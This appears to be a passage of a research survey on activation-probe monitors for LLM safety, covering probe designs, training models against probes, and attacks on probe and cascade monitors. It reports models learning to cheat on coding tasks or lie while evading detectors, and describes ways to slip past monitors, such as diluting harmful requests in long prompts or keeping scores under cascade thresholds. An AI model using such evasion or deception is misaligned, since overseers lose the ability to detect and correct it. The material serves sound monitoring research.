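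### Are the extra facets necessary?

Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*, trained a separate polytope for each BeaverTails category. When they started from random directions in Qwen2 1.5B, the best number of facets ranged from 5 to 25. But for discrimination and violence, adding facets did not improve accuracy, and the number of facets that fired on each unsafe example grew in proportion, so the new facets were mostly duplicates.

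When the facets were initialized from clusters of unsafe examples in an SAE's feature space, two were enough for 12 of the 14 categories in Qwen3.5 9B, with accuracies of about 95% to 99%. This suggests that much of the apparent complexity came from the learning method rather than from the way the model represents harm. The result is less striking because the clustering score used to choose the number of facets cannot choose fewer than two. The smaller Qwen2 also lost accuracy in some categories. For child abuse, its accuracy fell from 93% with five randomly initialized facets to 83% with two initialized from clusters.

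Uehara and colleagues also replaced flat facets with cones, which training can widen or narrow. In a single monitor with 36 constraints covering all the categories, flat facets wrongly flagged an average of 7.9% of safe examples, and cones 3.8%. Both missed between 5% and 6% of unsafe examples. If the 36 flat tests were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.23% each would produce the 7.9% total. Uehara and colleagues attribute the flat monitor's weaker performance to the unequal scales of its facets, so the comparison is weak evidence that the boundary needs to be curved. All the test examples came from the same dataset as the training examples.

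### Adding curvature only when needed

Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, start from a linear probe and add curvature one degree at a time. They average a prompt's activations over its tokens to get a vector z (other monitors use attention or recurrence to combine tokens), then compute

s = w₀ + w · z + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ (uₖᵣ · z)ᵏ

where k runs from 2 to 5 and r from 1 to 64. Each extra term projects z on a learned direction u, raises the result to the power k and gives it a weight λ. Squaring a weighted sum produces products of coordinates, so the second-degree terms can respond to pairs. With 64 directions per degree, the polynomial for Gemma 3 27B has 1.4 million adjustable numbers. The linear probe has 5,377.

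Training fits the linear probe first and freezes it, then fits the squared terms to correct its errors, and so on up to the fifth degree. The classifier can therefore stop at any degree. In use, it converts the running score into a probability of harm and adds the next degree only if the answer is uncertain. For example, it might stop if the linear probe gives 0.97 but go on to the squared terms if it gives 0.6. On Gemma, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt, on average, than the linear probe. Stopping early saves computation but doesn't reduce the number of training examples needed.

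The main dataset was WildGuardMix, which has 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts, many of them adversarial. The validation prompts came from the same pool as the training prompts, while the test prompts came from a separate set. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of flagged prompts that are harmful with the share of harmful prompts that get flagged.

| Model | Linear, validation | Polynomial, validation | Linear, test | Polynomial, test |
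|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.8 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 88.9 |
| Qwen3 30B | 95.8 | 97.6 | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 97.4 | 98.1 | 86.7 | 88.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.1 | 97.2 | 83.2 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe gained between 0.04 and 1.35 points on the test set. Both kinds of probe scored about 9 to 13 points lower on test prompts than on validation prompts, so the change of prompts affected scores far more than the shape of the boundary did. For Qwen3, a gain of almost two points on validation prompts nearly disappeared on the test set.

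Moving a linear probe to a better layer can help as much as switching to a polynomial probe. In Llama 3.2 3B, a linear probe scored 83.2 at layer 16 and 84.6 at layer 12, while a polynomial probe scored 84.5 at layer 16.

The polynomial helped more in some cases. In one layer of Gemma, it was almost ten percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts involving stereotypes and discrimination. Oldfield and colleagues also tested probes from that layer on ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts with different labelling rules. The polynomial had an F1 of 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe, and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 12.5%. Overfitting would have produced the opposite result, although this one comes from one layer of one model. With tens of thousands of examples, a restricted polynomial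 can evidently learn patterns that hold on new data. Oldfield and colleagues did not test small datasets, where they expect overfitting to be a bigger problem.

### Naming and correcting what a monitor detects

To study a single direction, a developer can sort texts by their projection on it and read the highest-scoring ones. If the probe flags too much violent fiction, the developer can find a direction for fiction and subtract it from the probe's weights. This changes each prompt's score in proportion to how strongly fiction is present, whatever else the prompt contains.

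When the boundary is curved, changing one coordinate of the activation doesn't have a fixed effect on the harm score. If the score is z₁z₂, for example, raising z₁ increases the score when z₂ is positive and lowers it when z₂ is negative. Whether z₁ is evidence of harm therefore depends on the rest of the activation, and a correction that works on one prompt can backfire on another.

Oldfield and colleagues can calculate exactly how much each pair of coordinates adds to their polynomial's score, which is harder with an ordinary neural network. For a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb, the total score at the second degree was 18.11. The pairs that raised it most added about 0.005 each, or roughly 0.03% of the total. Gemma's activations contain more than 14 million pairs, so a list of the top contributors explains almost none of the score. They acknowledge that these combinations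 are dense and hard for people to interpret.

A set of flat tests, or facets, is easier to work with because a developer can name each one and raise its threshold without changing the others. This is impossible with a single direction that lumps all harm together. But an auditor has to check every facet, including those that never fired in training and might fire on unfamiliar prompts. Raising one facet's threshold also won't remove a false alarm if another facet triggers it too.

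### The case for shallow probes

Lee and Kondor argue for simple probes because a sufficiently powerful classifier can compute a property that the model never represented, in which case its success reveals more about the classifier than about the model. They also require that a probe's success not depend on which coordinates a model uses. Two models can give identical outputs while storing the same information in different coordinates, just as two maps can show the same city with different grids.

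Under mild conditions, the last-layer activations of two such models are provably related by h′ = Ah + b, where A is an invertible matrix and b is a fixed shift. A suitable family of probes should therefore be able to produce the same scores after any such change. If the family must also be shallow, meaning that every probe is a weighted sum of a fixed, finite set of functions, then only polynomials up to some maximum degree satisfy both requirements. Linear probes are the simplest useful case.

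The theorem gives no reason to prefer linear probes to the polynomials that Oldfield and colleagues use, since fifth-degree polynomials also meet its conditions. Whether it counts against small neural networks depends on how "shallow" is defined. A network of fixed size can absorb a change of coordinates into its first layer, and fails the conditions only because adding two such networks generally gives a larger one. The restricted quadratics that worked best in Lee and Kondor's own experiments fail for the same reason, since the sum of two of them is usually not a product of two weighted sums. The proof also covers only the last layer, whereas monitors often use middle layers.

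The experiments provide a stronger reason to keep the degree low. When Lee and Kondor combined probe scores to detect words with three grammatical properties at once, second-degree terms improved the AUC by up to 0.02, and third-degree terms added at most 0.001. Oldfield and colleagues also found that gains levelled off at high degrees. But both groups studied unhardened models, and if harm is already close to linear in those models, higher-degree terms can improve detection only slightly. A defence that removed the linear signal would make those terms more useful and the shortage of labelled examples more serious.

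One safety task does call for a product of two features, harm and refusal. Lee and Kondor tried to detect when a model had either answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one. If harm and refusal are each +1 when present and −1 when absent, their product is −1 for both kinds of mismatch and +1 otherwise. No weighted sum of the two separates the mismatches from the other cases. Using one score for harm and one for refusal, a linear classifier reached an AUC of 0.906, and the restricted quadratic classifier reached 0.976.

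A company that only wants to catch harmful requests that the model answers can find them by subtracting the refusal score from the harm score. If it also wants to catch needless refusals, it can multiply the two scores instead. The boundary is then curved, but an auditor can still name both quantities and check each one separately.

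## Does training a model against a monitor ruin the monitor?

A developer with a probe for harm or dishonesty can also use it during training, by penalising the model whenever its activations score too high. The probe may detect problems that people reading the text would miss, such as a lie they can't check. But training may change the activations without changing the behaviour, leaving the developer with a model that still misbehaves and a monitor that no longer detects it.

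### The dispute over training on internals

Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, argues that developers should never train a model against a monitor. He says they should train only on the model's final output, never on the process that produced it or on what a tool for inspecting that process finds, because people rely on those tools to learn that a model is misbehaving. He quotes a 2022 warning by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

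Mowshowitz's main evidence is an OpenAI experiment on chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. OpenAI penalised a model for writing about cheating on coding tasks. A little of this training improved the model's work without increasing its cheating, but more of it taught the model to cheat without mentioning it. Mowshowitz adds that the pressure to evade a monitor can be indirect, because a developer who fixes only the problems the monitor finds will tend to be left with those it misses. OpenAI had not yet observed this. The experiment concerned written reasoning, so it is only suggestive evidence about activations.

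Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argued in 2026 that such a ban is premature. All training optimises some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour, and he sees no reason in principle why activations must be a worse stand-in than outputs. Because training tends to take the easiest route, a probe only has to be harder to evade than the behaviour is to change. Nanda also considers it unsettled whether tools for reading activations are reliable enough for a final audit, the use that critics want to protect.

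The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nanda also worries about some versions of the practice. If the probe stays fixed, he expects a developer can probably fit a new one after training. If the developer keeps refitting the probe during training, the model may lose every representation that a probe could read, though he suspects refitting would also work better. *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* takes another middle position, accepting that the practice deserves its bad reputation but defending it in some circumstances.

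### Turning a probe's score into a loss

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, from September 2026, tests Nanda's two cases directly, using the probe as the only signal for better behaviour. The researchers tried to make two models less harmful, an abliterated Llama 3 8B and an early Mistral 7B with no refusal training, and to make the reasoning model Qwen3-14B more honest.

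At each step, the current model writes answers to eight prompts of the kind that invites the bad behaviour and eight that don't. The detector then scores every token of those answers. If an answer has T tokens and the detector consists of K tests, the loss is

(1/T) Σₜ Σₖ max(0, 1 + zₖ(hₜ)) + β · KL

where zₖ(hₜ) is the score that test k gives to the activation at token t. A positive score is an alarm. The first part is a hinge loss. A token that scores 1.5 adds 2.5 to the sum, one that scores −0.4 adds 0.6, and one at −1 or below adds nothing. Training therefore stops pushing on a token once it is safe by a clear margin.

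The second part of the loss keeps the model useful by penalizing drift from the original model on ordinary, harmless exchanges. It measures this drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' next-token probabilities. The constant β, which is 4 for Llama and 16 for the other two models, sets the weight of this penalty. The loss does not specify what a good response to a harmful request is.

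The researchers focused on two detectors, a single linear probe and a non-linear polytope monitor with 16 facets, which reads the activations through a learned encoder like Chen and colleagues' polytope. They fitted the harm detectors on 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers from BeaverTails, then either froze the detector or updated it after every change to the model. Updating required no new labels because they ran the same 1,500 labelled texts through the changed model and continued fitting from the previous weights.

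### What happens to a frozen probe

Training against frozen detectors drove the probe loss to zero, but the models kept complying with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which grades answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully harmful), stayed above 0.40.

The activations had moved across the boundary together. Suppose a probe flags scores above 0, and harmful answers score 2 on average while harmless answers score −2. If training lowers every score by 4, the averages become −2 and −6. Typical harmful answers then add nothing to the loss and are no longer flagged. But the two groups are still 4 units apart, so moving the threshold from 0 to −4 would restore the monitor. In the abliterated Llama, this kind of shift was visible within the first five training steps.

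A developer who only counted alarms would conclude that the training had worked. Testing the probe on a few answers known to be harmful would expose the problem.

### What happens when the probe keeps up

When the probe is updated, a uniform shift in activations no longer helps the model evade it, because the boundary moves with the activations. The model's answers keep scoring low only if their activations resemble those of harmless text. This probably explains why updating the probe changed the behaviour. The updated linear probes ended up as much as 90 degrees from their original direction.

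From each training run, the researchers picked the least harmful version of the model that kept at least 95% of its score on three general tests. They tested it on 40 new harmful requests, asked directly, with a GCG suffix, or with the reply forced to begin with agreement. The table shows the resulting StrongREJECT scores.

| Model | Training | Direct request | GCG | Forced agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
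| Mistral 7B | None | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen linear probe | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Frozen polytope | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated linear probe | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Updated polytope | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | None | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | Frozen linear probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | Frozen polytope | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
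| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | Updated linear probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
| Abliterated Llama 3 8B | Updated polytope | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Standard Llama 3 8B Instruct | Developer's own | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

The GCG scores are weak evidence of robustness, because GCG drew less harmful content from both untrained models than a direct request did. Forced agreement is a more informative test, because it raised the standard Llama's score from 0.09 to 0.59 but left the polytope-trained Llama at 0.07.

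The researchers call their results a proof of concept because none of these attacks was adaptive, and attackers have beaten other activation-based defences by optimising against them.

Updated probes also compared well with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers. After DPO with 750 pairs, Mistral scored 0.15 on direct requests and 0.66 under forced agreement. DPO needed about 5,000 pairs to match the probes' balance of safety and usefulness.

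The polytope left less harm than the linear probe, although the two had detected harm about equally well in the original models. This matches Chen and colleagues' steering results. The number of facets doesn't explain the difference, because on Mistral, polytopes with one to 64 facets gave much the same trade-off between harm and usefulness.

The honesty tests used MASK, a benchmark that compares a model's stated beliefs with its answers under pressure to contradict them. One prompt demands an article proving that *Tyrannosaurus rex* never existed. The original Qwen made up a whistleblower and a secret congressional hearing, while the polytope-trained version defended the fossil record. Overall, the share of answers that did not contradict the model's stated belief rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with an updated linear probe, 0.70 with the non-linear polytope and 0.75 with a polytope that read the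 activations directly.

The ranking of the two polytopes means little, since the 0.05 gap between them is only five of the 100 prompts. The researchers also chose each version of the model by its MASK score, which probably makes all three results look better than they should. But the probes were trained on a different dataset, in which models lie because they are told to, so the gain shows some transfer to lying under pressure.

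### Harmless answers that are not refusals

The selected models trained with updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of their responses to harmful prompts. Asked for a bomb-making tutorial, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" can be a very tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other answers looked like compliance but contained nothing usable, such as a cryptocurrency-mining script that did no hijacking.

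Many responses, especially from Mistral, were disrupted text such as endless repetition or a bare list of numbers. Such responses get excellent harm scores, as broken models did in the INSEP benchmark, and the usefulness tests miss the problem because they contain only ordinary tasks. After the honesty training, responses stayed coherent and on topic.

This is consistent with the loss, which penalises activations that look harmful but doesn't otherwise constrain what the model produces. A developer could presumably add examples of good refusals to the training, though the models might then learn a refusal direction that an attacker could delete.

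### Hard to ablate, easy to overwrite

The researchers ran Heretic, the automatic abliteration tool, on the trained models. For those trained with updated detectors, the harm score changed by between −0.03 and +0.07. The same attack raised the harm score of standard Llama 3 8B Instruct from 0.09 to 0.76.

The smallest changes are within the noise, since the Llama trained with an updated linear probe scored 0.22 on direct requests in the earlier evaluation and 0.35 at the start of this one. The difference from the standard model is far too large to be noise, but it may partly reflect how Heretic works. Heretic tries 200 edits and keeps the one that leaves the fewest refusals. This search has little to improve when a model almost never refuses, so an attacker who selected edits for harmful compliance instead might do better.

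Models were less resistant when the researchers trained them against probes refitted from scratch at every step. Heretic raised the harm score by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models.

Further training removed the protection easily. The researchers fine-tuned the polytope-trained Llama on 400 ordinary conversations with no harmful content, and its harm score rose from 0.09 to 0.83. Standard Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same treatment. The new safety may exist only as a small add-on to the weights of a model that otherwise complies, though the researchers did not test this explanation. Anyone who adapted such an open model to a harmless purpose could remove its safety by accident.

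### Can a new probe read the trained model?

To see whether training had hidden the properties themselves, the researchers fitted new linear probes to the trained models and tested them on new examples from the same datasets.

| Model and property | Original model | After training on updated linear probe | After training on updated polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
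| Llama 3 8B, harmfulness | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3-14B, dishonesty | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

These AUCs, each from the best layer, barely differ from the original ones. For harmfulness, new probes did equally well on models trained against frozen detectors, even though the frozen probes had stopped flagging harm. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, had already found that retraining probes after this kind of training recovered high accuracy. They also found little practical benefit in training against several probes at once.

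Nanda's fear about refitting therefore did not come true here, although there was a hint of it in some later layers, where harm became harder to read when the researchers refitted the probe from scratch at every step. The training was also short, at 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and a developer who trains for thousands of steps would apply far more pressure.

The AUCs also leave out the cases most important for monitoring. The harm probes were tested on BeaverTails answers, which other models wrote, so good scores show that the trained model still represents harmful text differently when it reads it. The harmful answers that the trained model itself still writes may be harder to catch, because it writes them despite a penalty on high scores. The honesty result has a similar gap, since the probe was a poor detector of lies told under pressure even before training. On MASK, a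 new probe's AUC was 0.73 for the original Qwen, and 0.72 and 0.69 after training.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) proposes five levels at which a property can remain monitorable. At the first, the original probe still works. At the next three, detecting the property requires a new linear probe, a non-linear probe, or a probe on another layer. At the last, only a separate model reading the text can detect it. If a frozen probe stops detecting the property, that shows a failure only at the first level.

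They also show how a property can drop below the second level. They trained an image model to classify birds while repeatedly erasing the linear trace of the background at one layer. A new linear probe at that layer then had an AUC of 0.59, but a non-linear probe scored above 0.98, and linear probes worked again within two layers. The erasure had equalized the average activations for land and water, but not the correlations between coordinates. For example, two coordinates might rise together for land and move in opposite directions for water, so that only their product reveals the background. A developer who checked only that layer with linear probes would wrongly conclude that the information was gone.

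### Two ways to lower the score

Fel and colleagues trace part of the damage to the way the score enters training. Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes answer y, and s(y) the probe's score for that answer. The average penalty is Σ π(y)s(y), and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

Σ s(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇s(y)

Training against a monitor can lower the average score by making high-scoring answers rarer or by lowering the score of an answer whose words stay the same. Suppose a model writes a harmful answer half the time, with a score of 4, and otherwise writes a harmless one that scores 0. The average is 2. Training can lower it to 1 by making the harmful answer half as common, or by changing the model's activations so that the same harmful answer scores 2.

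*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* let gradients flow through the probe's score, which opens the second route. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the score as a fixed reward, so it uses only the first. When Fel and colleagues trained models not to cheat on tasks, the cheating stopped, but the original probe degraded substantially if gradients flowed through it. A refitted linear probe recovered the signal. Without those gradients, the original probe stayed largely reliable.

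A developer can close the second route completely by computing the score on a frozen copy of the original model. The developer runs the trained model's answers through the copy, whose activations for a given text never change, so the trained model can lower its penalty only by changing what it writes. Fel and colleagues tried this in the harmfulness setting of the September study, using a difference-in-means direction as the probe. The resulting models were less harmful than equally useful models trained with continuously updated probes, and were easier to monitor afterwards. However, the developer has to run a second model throughout training.

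A developer can also penalise a model for using a concept rather than for representing it. Let v be the concept's direction, z the activation, and g the gradient of the model's output with respect to z. The penalty (g·v)² is zero when the output doesn't respond to changes along v, whether or not the concept is present. A variant, (g·v)²(z·v)², is also zero when the activation has no component along v, so a model can satisfy it by erasing the concept. In the last layer of the bird classifier, the original background probe remained nearly perfect under the first penalty, but its accuracy fell towards chance under the variant.

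However, erasure is not inevitable. Fel and colleagues used this approach to stop preference training from making the language model OLMo 3 sycophantic. The original sycophancy probe's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but an unrestricted linear probe remained perfect.

### When a detector teaches honesty and when it teaches evasion

A model can learn to evade a lie detector through its wording even if the detector reads the original model's activations, which training does not change. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) used such a detector to help label training data. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1. If the detector catches 70% of lies, a lie picked at random receives 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 on average, so telling the truth should be rewarded much more.

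But when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, reinforcement learning produced models that lied in more than 85% of their answers. The models had learned to tell the lies the detector missed. Reinforcement learning produced honest models when the detector caught more than about 90% of lies, or when a strong KL penalty kept the model close to an honest one. DPO learns from existing answers, which gives a model little chance to explore, and with realistic detectors it produced models that lied less than 25% of the time.

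Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) also found that training against a probe can lead the model to evade it. The September study summarises their work and Cundy and Gleave's as showing that the outcome depends on the detector's quality, the training algorithm and how strongly training keeps the model near its starting point. The study's own successes fit this pattern, since it used a KL anchor and updated its detectors to keep them accurate.

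Nanda's later experiments give reason for caution about relying on rewards alone. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) penalised a small Qwen model whenever a probe or another language model caught it cheating on coding tasks. Most runs still ended in cheating. When the monitor was a probe, the model first found cheats that the probe already missed. Later its activations also shifted, although no gradient passed through the probe. This result is less hopeful than Fel and colleagues' finding that the original probe stays largely reliable under those conditions. The studies differed in tasks, probes and length of training, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

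Better-designed monitors did reduce bad behaviour in two other settings, medical advice and short biographies. Wong and colleagues also simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made mistakes at random. These worked at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random mistakes have no pattern for a model to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work as a training signal.

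## Do probe monitors hold up when attackers aim at them?

Training can teach a model to evade a probe because training changes the weights. Users of a hosted model can change only their prompts and usually can't see the monitor's score, but they can keep rewriting a request until some version gets through. Google DeepMind, Reflection AI and Anthropic have all tested probes on large models with such users in mind. More elaborate probes caught more harmful requests that differed from their training examples, but there is much less evidence that they resist requests written to defeat them.

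### Finding a short attack in a long prompt

Kramár and colleagues built their Gemini probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to tell apart from legitimate work, because a security engineer and a criminal may both ask a model to find weaknesses in code. Gemini also accepts very long prompts. The long harmless prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly source code, and the researchers made long attacks by inserting a harmful request into similar text. They trained most probes only on shorter prompts, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

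A probe scores each token and then combines the scores. A plain linear probe averages them, which works badly when the harmful part is short relative to the prompt. Suppose an attack takes up 500 tokens that score 5 each, and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens, the average is 2, well above a threshold of 0. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.997, almost the same as the −1 for a harmless prompt.

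An attention probe gives some tokens more weight than others. It passes each activation through a small neural network to get a vector y, then computes

Σ exp(q·y)(v·y) / Σ exp(q·y)

where both sums run over all the tokens. Here v·y is a token's score, and the learned vector q determines its weight. If each attack token in the example gets 100 times the weight of any other token, the attack carries 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only 5% in the long one. The weighted average for the long prompt is then −0.68, still below the threshold.

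Kramár and colleagues' MultiMax probe instead takes the highest value of v·y anywhere in the prompt for each of several learned vectors v, then adds these values. Extra text can't dilute the attack's score, but a longer prompt contains more tokens that might score high by chance. A third design, rolling attention, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest average, so a single odd token matters less.

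The table gives error rates on nine sets of test prompts. The "linear peak" probe smooths a linear probe's scores along the prompt and keeps the highest smoothed value. The last column shows results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model the researchers prompted to classify the same requests. They set each probe's threshold on separate prompts, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

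| Test prompts | Linear average | Linear peak | Attention | MultiMax | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless prompts flagged* | | | | | | |
| Short, ordinary | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short, about security | 11.4% | 16.8% | 10.1% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Long, ordinary | 0.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% | 7.8% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Several turns, about security | 8.2% | 75.4% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
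| *Attacks missed* | | | | | | |
| Short | 13.7% | 11.4% | 10.0% | 15.3% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long | 99.1% | 1.7% | 87.9% | 0.4% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Several turns | 63.3% | 5.4% | 35.9% | 30.5% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 5.2% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 14.2% | 43.4% | 44.8% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

A probe's performance depends heavily on how it combines scores across tokens. A linear probe misses nearly every long attack if it averages the scores, while it misses almost none if it uses the highest one. But the highest-score version also flags three quarters of the harmless conversations about security, which would make it unusable alone. The rolling attention probe detects long attacks about as well as this version but with far fewer false alarms, so the more complex design mainly improves precision here.

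The attacks rewritten as stories come closest to a deliberate attempt to get past the monitor. Gemini 2.5 Pro put each harmful request inside a story, and an automatic grader checked that the model's answer was still harmful. Rolling attention missed 42.5% of these prompts, only slightly fewer than the 47.6% missed by the plain average, but some other elaborate probes did much better. A version of rolling attention that kept the highest token scores, as MultiMax does, missed 23.0%, and a design found by AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program-search system, missed 27.6%. Kramár and colleagues call this set "adaptive red teaming", but Gemini 2.5 Pro made only one attempt per request. They had also tried a version that revised its prompts after feedback, but it did not work significantly better.

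They conclude that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks". They also cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who argue that reducing it significantly is extremely hard and perhaps impossible.

### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade runs a monitor that needs little compute on every input, and one that needs more compute only when necessary. In the Gemini version, a prompt passes if the probe's score is below a lower threshold and triggers an alarm if the score is above an upper one. If the score falls between the two, a language model classifies the prompt.

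The cascade that Kramár and colleagues highlight sends 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and makes fewer errors, by their weighted measure, than either the probe or Flash alone. Another setting still beats Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but it is plausible because the two monitors have different weaknesses. Flash misses about half as many attacks rewritten as stories as the rolling-attention probe does, while the probe misses fewer known jailbreaks. Sending Flash too many prompts makes the cascade worse, because Flash's answer then replaces the probe's in cases where the probe was reliable.

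An attacker can get past a cascade either by pushing the probe's score below the lower threshold, so that the language model never reads the prompt, or by keeping the score between the thresholds and fooling the language model. A developer can make the first attack harder by lowering that threshold, but this costs more because the language model then has to read more harmless prompts. A cascade can therefore use an imprecise probe safely, as long as attackers can't push its scores very low.

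### A probe that keeps track of the conversation

A harmless-looking command may be harmful because of something the user said earlier. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that Reflection AI built to address this problem in its 501-billion-parameter model Beam. For every token, a small neural network reduces the activation from 5,120 numbers to 64. A recurrent unit then updates a running state of 128 numbers, replacing part of the old state with new information. The probe's score depends on this state, so it can reflect earlier messages. The probe has about 350,000 parameters.

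The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks of conversation, each a single request, explanation or action. A language model divided the conversations into chunks and labelled them by working through a fixed set of policy questions. In one test conversation, a user described destroying billing records as routine cleanup after a customer had left. The probe flagged both the request and the model's steps to carry it out, while the language model Kimi K3 flagged neither when given the same text.

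The table compares the recurrent probe with three other monitors. The stateless probe scores each token from its current activation only, which it passes through a small non-linear layer. Alfano and colleagues did not test a plain linear probe. They set every monitor's thresholds to flag at most about 5% of harmless validation conversations.

| Monitor | Harmful chunks flagged | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful conversations flagged | Harmless conversations flagged |
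|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Stateless probe | 83.3% | 8.7% | 92.7% | 5.3% |
| Attention probe | 88.4% | 16.7% | 93.0% | 6.0% |
| Kimi K3, reading text | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |

The recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks and Kimi K3 caught 72.7%, partly because the probe also flagged more harmless chunks. To compare the monitors fairly, Alfano and colleagues also averaged detection over all false-alarm rates up to 10%, on the same scale as AUC. On chunks, the recurrent probe scored 0.884, the stateless probe 0.835 and Kimi K3 0.781, so the recurrent probe still led, but by less. On whole conversations, the two probes scored nearly the same, at 0.950 and 0.939.

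Memory therefore mainly helps locate the harm. The stateless probe does well without it, probably because Beam has already mixed information from earlier tokens into each activation. The comparison with Kimi K3 also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labels from the same process that labelled the test set, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy.

Finding the harmful chunk matters if the developer wants to stop the harm without ending the conversation. Of the 2,828 harmful test conversations, the probe first raised an alarm during the first harmful chunk in 1,586, before it in 279, and after it in 795, when the model may already have helped. The probe raised no alarm in the remaining 168.

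### Replaying recorded attacks

Alfano and colleagues also tested the probe on attacks by Shade, an automated red-teaming agent from the security company Gray Swan. Shade had made 15,507 attempts to get Beam to carry out 88 harmful behaviours, and 1,282 (8.27%) had succeeded. The researchers ran the successful conversations through Beam again with the probe on. The probe flagged 1,171 of them before Beam began to answer and 24 more during the answer. If every flagged conversation had been blocked, the success rate would have fallen to 0.56% (87 attempts).

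This is good evidence that the probe detects attacks that get past Beam's own refusals. It is weaker evidence about attackers who know about the probe, because Shade attacked Beam without the probe in place. A live attacker would drop the prompts that the probe detects and build on the ones that get through. For 16 of the 88 behaviours, at least one recorded attack already evades the probe.

An attacker could get past the probe just by repeating attacks, without learning from failures. About 6.8% of the successful attacks escaped the probe. If each new working attack independently had that chance of escaping, an attacker with ten of them would have about an even chance that at least one escapes. At Shade's success rate, finding ten working attacks would take around 120 attempts. The actual number would vary a lot, since all the escapes came from 16 behaviours, and a company could close an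 account after blocking nine attacks from it. But an attacker who learned from each failure would presumably need fewer attempts.

Measured resistance also depends on the attacker. To produce training data, Alfano and colleagues built a red-teaming agent that can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try a different continuation. With 256 queries per objective, it got Beam to comply with 84% of a sample of harmful objectives, compared with 54% for PAIR. This test, too, used Beam without the probe. Still, a low success rate for one attacker is weak evidence of how a stronger one would do.

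### A live test of a linear probe

The best evidence on attackers who face a working probe comes from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic uses constitutional classifiers, which are separate language models, to block requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately. Attackers got past it by scattering a request through harmless text, or by having Claude answer in a code that made sense only alongside the prompt. A newer classifier read the prompt and the answer together, which helped against both tricks but cost 50% more to run.

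Cunningham and colleagues then added a linear probe that reads the activations from every layer of Claude at every token. Training it raised a problem, because each label covers a whole exchange and a harmful exchange usually begins harmlessly. Their solution was to weight each token's error by

exp(z/τ) / Σ exp(z/τ)

where z is the probe's score averaged over the latest 16 tokens, the sum runs over the tokens of the exchange, and τ is set to 1. If one token scores −2 and another scores 3, they get 0.7% and 99.3% of the weight. The harmless opening of a harmful exchange therefore counts for very little, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange counts heavily.

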